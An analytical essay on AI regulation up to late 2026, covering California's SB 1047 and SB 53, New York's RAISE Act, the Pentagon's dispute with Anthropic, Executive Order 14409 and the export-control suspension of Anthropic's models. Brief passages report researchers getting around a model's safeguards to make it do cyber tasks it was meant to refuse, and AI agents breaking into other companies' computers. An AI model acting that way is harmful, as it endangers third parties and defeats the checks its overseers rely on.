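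The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the usual protections for a company facing a fine. The company can see the evidence and respond in writing to preliminary findings, and the Commission has to act within time limits.

### California's failed bill and its successor

The American bill closest to the 2023 framing was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. The bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who warned of "human extinction".

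The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

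The state Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May, but large parts of the industry, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between early June and late August. In the August amendments, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and made it harder for the attorney general to seek penalties before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed.

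Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The objection is reasonable, but if small models were his main worry, he could have asked for a broader bill, and industry pressure may have mattered more than he said. The bill's supporters saw the danger as urgent, and the center's policy counsel called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release on the California State Senate website.

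Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended focusing on transparency. He signed the resulting law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state's emergency services office of serious incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits during the final negotiations, and SB 53 has neither SB 1047's shutdown requirement nor its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

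### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of its text with duties close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

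| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main safety duty | Written protocol and shutdown capability before training | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| Can the law forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
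| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois took up its own measure, SB 315, in 2026. In both California and New York, the rules that could have stopped a release were the ones that did not become law. This is weak evidence that legislators rejected the warnings, because they had first voted for the stricter versions. The governors were the obstacle, and an audience that can veto a bill matters more than one that can only express support.

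### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that the extinction narrative has already shaped policy and drawn attention away from harms that AI causes now. Their evidence includes von der Leyen's speech, SB 1047, and the choice of Bengio to chair one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They reason that politicians and the public have limited attention, so time spent on a speculative future leaves less for issues such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

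The study reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It found that the papers often compared machines with people in misleading ways and almost never discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not treat existential risk scenarios as a priority. The study did not examine any laws, so its findings are not evidence about what legislators did, though they may be a good reason to distrust the papers.

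The claim of influence is well supported for SB 1047, partly supported for the EU, and much less convincing for the US federal government. Bareis and colleagues say that Trump's ties to Elon Musk and Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, Vance attacked excessive regulation in a speech in Paris, and Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047.

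The AI Act is hard to reconcile with the claim that present harms were crowded out. Its first provisions to apply, in February 2025, banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. A company that violates a ban can be fined up to 7% of its turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on systemic risk. Even the "systemic" risks include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The larger batch of the AI Office's first requests dealt with copyright. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported.

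The best evidence on the other side is that the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas from August 2026 to December 2027, while enforcement of the rules on systemic risk began on schedule. This could mean that the EU prioritized regulating frontier models over protecting people such as job applicants. However, the delay has explanations unrelated to extinction. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators attributed it to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Companies had also lobbied for it.

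SB 53 is a better example of a law devoted almost entirely to catastrophe. But California passed separate laws on deepfakes and AI companions around the same time, and Colorado adopted a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, before any state had enacted one on frontier models. Legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but little in the laws they enacted suggests this.

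Virkkunen, who is in charge of enforcing the AI Act, does not seem convinced by the narrative. She suggested that some companies' warnings about extinction might be marketing, and said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, though she also worried about biological weapons and terrorists. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Bareis and colleagues also finished their paper before the incidents of 2026. Agents that break into other companies' computers are a present harm, even if they are nowhere near wiping out humanity.

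### Emergency law or product safety?

Floyd's legal definition treats a new law as exceptional if it is permissible only because of the threat. The AI Act seems quite clearly not to meet this definition. It rests on Article 114, which requires a law to improve the working of the internal market. In 2000 the EU's highest court struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because it did not do this sufficiently, despite the deaths smoking causes. A threat to human survival would likewise not have made the AI Act lawful if it had failed this requirement. The EU also did not need such a threat, because the prospect of 27 different national laws on AI was enough to justify common rules.

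The duties are familiar from product law. Manufacturers have to test machinery and toys, document the risks and report serious accidents, and authorities can order dangerous products off the market. The power to recall an AI model is similar to the one regulators regularly use to recall cars and baby seats. Even SB 1047's shutdown requirement has a precedent in EU law, which has long required most industrial machines to have an emergency stop. American states can legislate for public safety without showing that anyone's survival is at stake. A developer might challenge a disclosure duty as compelled speech, but a court could uphold it for the same reasons as a warning label.

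Floyd's word "permissible" matters because it points to what a legislature could not otherwise have done. Someone who considers the new laws exceptional could instead read "only because of the threat" as a claim about causes, since without the fear of catastrophe, legislators probably wouldn't have written rules about models that escape human control. But that reading would make almost any safety law an emergency measure. Aviation safety law, for example, exists largely because people fear plane crashes. Miotti's ban on large training runs would have been harder to classify, since a court might well have asked whether anything short of a grave danger could justify it.

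The thresholds of harm also suggest that legislators were thinking of large accidents rather than extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An explosion that large at a chemical plant would qualify if an AI system had caused it through a cyberattack. Corry would probably see these laws as riskification, because they set up permanent routines for dealing with a range of possible harms.

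SB 53 does not clearly fit Floyd's third branch, which covers security agencies that take on a new subject. The law sends incident reports about AI models to the emergency services office, which normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, but it does not give that office any power to shut a model down.

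## Compulsion and pre-release review in the United States in 2026

Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials stop the release of a frontier model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force one of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. The Pentagon had threatened the company in February because it would not let the armed forces use its models without restrictions. The threat and the removal both went well beyond the reporting duties of 2023, but officials justified them by military need and cyber defence rather than human survival.

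### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to run models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude, its family of models, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

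In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept that wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act against it or designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

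The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the DPA would have implied that the country needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too risky to keep. An official could believe both of a useful but unreliable product, but the Pentagon could hardly act on both at once.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the DPA threat probably relied on Title I, which covers compulsory contracts. If so, an order would have required Anthropic to supply a service on terms it had rejected.

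It is unclear whether Title I would have let the government force Anthropic to lift its restrictions on Claude. The statute applies to any company the president finds capable of performing a contract, and Anthropic was already running Claude for the Pentagon. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without restrictions. This argument would have been stronger if the Pentagon had wanted the model retrained to refuse less, since the company would have had to make something new. It would have been weaker if the Pentagon only wanted two clauses deleted from a contract. No court had to decide, because the Pentagon carried out its other threat instead.

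### Two designations, two rulings

Trump and Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on social media on 27 February, and Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they told every federal agency to permanently stop using the company's products. They also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work. Anthropic received the formal notice by email on 4 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

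The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, it challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk under a military procurement law. That law defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin issued a provisional ruling for Anthropic in March and a final one on 27 August. She found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage, and called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that she made her injunction permanent.

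The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

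On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

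The government supported its case with two examples. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that the model would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery.

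The court also excused the Pentagon for acting before Anthropic had much chance to respond, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The war was a serious reason for haste, but the Pentagon kept using Claude after the designation and had given itself up to six months to remove it. The matter could still have been urgent, since the armed forces can't replace important software overnight, but the continued use makes it harder to see why Anthropic could not have had a few weeks to reply.

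On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

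The stated justification was military need. The March 2023 letter had warned that people might lose control of AI, whereas the Pentagon worried that Anthropic had too much control over a model the armed forces depended on. The Pentagon has also accepted similar limits from OpenAI, which says its military contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's limits may differ from Anthropic's in important ways, either in wording or in enforcement. Still, the comparison suggests that the dispute was partly about the limits, partly about who gets to decide, and perhaps also about bad relations with Anthropic.

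### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says Mythos triggered the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up, among other things, classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Biden's order had instead used a published compute threshold, so developers could check for themselves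 whether a model met it.

The other was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure and need to fix their systems before attackers have the same model.

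Trump also specified that this section of the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under that section, and elsewhere the order preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law.

The order's stated purposes are cyber defence and "global AI dominance". It directs agencies to protect government networks, create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention extinction or loss of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in a system, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. Three days after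 the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, which would be surprising if the government thought those models might escape human control.

In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), J. Benton Heath objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The order cites no particular statute, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws". That would matter little if the review were purely voluntary, since officials don't need a special power to accept help from a willing company.

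### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models: Fable 5, which was on sale to the public, and Mythos 5, its counterpart for a smaller group of approved users. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, prohibiting it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

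In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither requires the president to declare an emergency, unlike the law Biden used for foreign customers of cloud companies.

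Commerce was applying these powers in a new way. Companies had relied on three of its advisory opinions, which said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce did not yet have that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the rule on military intelligence to restrict foreigners everywhere, whatever their country or purpose. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, likewise called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

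The immediate cause was a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed this on to officials. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists agreed in an open letter that the capability was not unique to Fable 5.

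Some reporting gave another motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it. On either account, the danger was that people would misuse the model, mainly for hacking, rather than that an AI system would act on its own.

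On 26 June Lutnick let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce then lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. His use of "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order that had disclaimed any permit system four weeks earlier.

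Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. This is fairly close to the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Congress had never created such an agency, so Commerce acted with no published standard for how safe a model had to be, and Anthropic had no hearing before it lost a product.

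### Is the framework voluntary?

OpenAI was the next company to delay a release. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of launching it openly as planned. Altman said the government had asked for this, which he called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. About a week later CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which organisations could use the newest models, which companies had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied giving approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the CNBC story.

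The administration finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), in The Blaze, summarises some details that leaked to Axios. Officials reportedly review only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The developer places the model in a secure environment, and its employees have limited use of it during the 30-day review. The tests and the framework are classified. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework.

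Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto" licensing. He argues that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public can have a model, all without explicit authority from Congress. In his view, the steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does, and companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already made a similar complaint, describing the June order as establishing an involuntary preapproval system.

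Secrecy strengthens Conner's argument. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) points out that because the threshold is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps choose early partners, which makes participation commercially valuable, and a company that stays out might lose important customers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but doubts that the criteria need to be secret. For decades, the US government has published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified.

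The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence of a penalty for refusing review than Conner suggests. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government. Commerce acted because of a reported flaw, not because the company had declined to hand over the model. But officials were evidently prepared to punish what they saw as a lack of cooperation. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". There is no clear public example of a leading developer refusing a review under the framework, so the consequences of refusing are hard to predict.

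"Voluntary" therefore accurately describes the order's text, but it is misleading about what the leading American developers can safely do. The published order doesn't require them to submit a model and sets no penalty if they don't. In practice, a company with a powerful closed model would take a large risk by releasing it without showing it to officials first, or by ignoring their requests about who should have it. In one respect this is worse for companies than licensing, because a licensed company would normally know the standard it had to meet and could appeal a refusal. Anthropic's cooperation before the launch gave it no assurance that Fable 5 could stay on sale. Developers of open models seem to be in a different position, if the leaked exemption is correct.

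In October the rules were still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models they cover, who has seen them, and whether they stop companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers struggled to get access to new American models that autumn.

On 4 October, five days after Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief fits the administration's emphasis on national security. But the appointment does not by itself give the force power over companies, so it is weak evidence of compulsion.

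### Did the 2023 warnings have a delayed effect?

The measures of 2026 came roughly three years after the statement on extinction. Perhaps the 2023 framing failed to produce strong measures at the time but prepared officials and companies to accept them later.

There is some evidence that the 2023 warnings influenced the events of 2026. The safety institutes routinely carried out the outside testing that the March 2023 letter and Altman's Senate testimony had called for, so companies had already been providing early access for nearly two years when officials asked for it in 2026. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, also restricted Mythos before the government intervened. A company whose chief executive had not signed might have been less cautious.

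The case is stronger for a simpler explanation, that the government was responding to a new cybersecurity risk. Trump had promised not to burden AI companies, but he changed course less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is an obvious concern for any government, whatever its views on extinction. The legal tools were also older than the 2023 warnings. Congress had passed the statutes used against Anthropic in 2018 or earlier, and American officials were controlling exports of encryption software in the 1990s.

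The content of the review also suggests that its aim is to give defenders a head start over hackers rather than to protect human survival. Trump's order requires tests only of cyber capabilities. A government worried about human survival would presumably test whether a model could copy itself, deceive its overseers or help make a biological weapon, all of which Biden's order covered. It would also have good reason to review open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, and to review models before companies use them internally. Trump's review is tied to release and reportedly exempts open models.

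AI capabilities explain the government's actions in 2026 better than that year's incidents do. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to light only in July, so they cannot have caused the June order or the Fable 5 suspension. They may have made officials more determined to complete the framework in August. They probably influenced the employees of leading AI companies who asked the government that summer to "deliberately pace" AI development, though The Blaze attributes their letter to Mythos and other emerging threats.

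The Pentagon dispute fits neither explanation very well. Claude's growing abilities made it worth fighting over, but officials did not claim that the abilities themselves were the danger. The concern for safety in the 2023 framing may help explain why Anthropic was willing to lose a contract over its restrictions, but it does not explain why the government tried to remove them.

The 2023 warnings probably influenced how the government reviews models more than its decision to start controlling their release. June 2026 was a good time for leaders to cite the warnings to justify emergency measures, since a powerful model was already on sale and the administration was ready to force it off the market, but Lutnick cited national security instead. Officials may still have privately feared something worse than hacking and chosen more familiar language.
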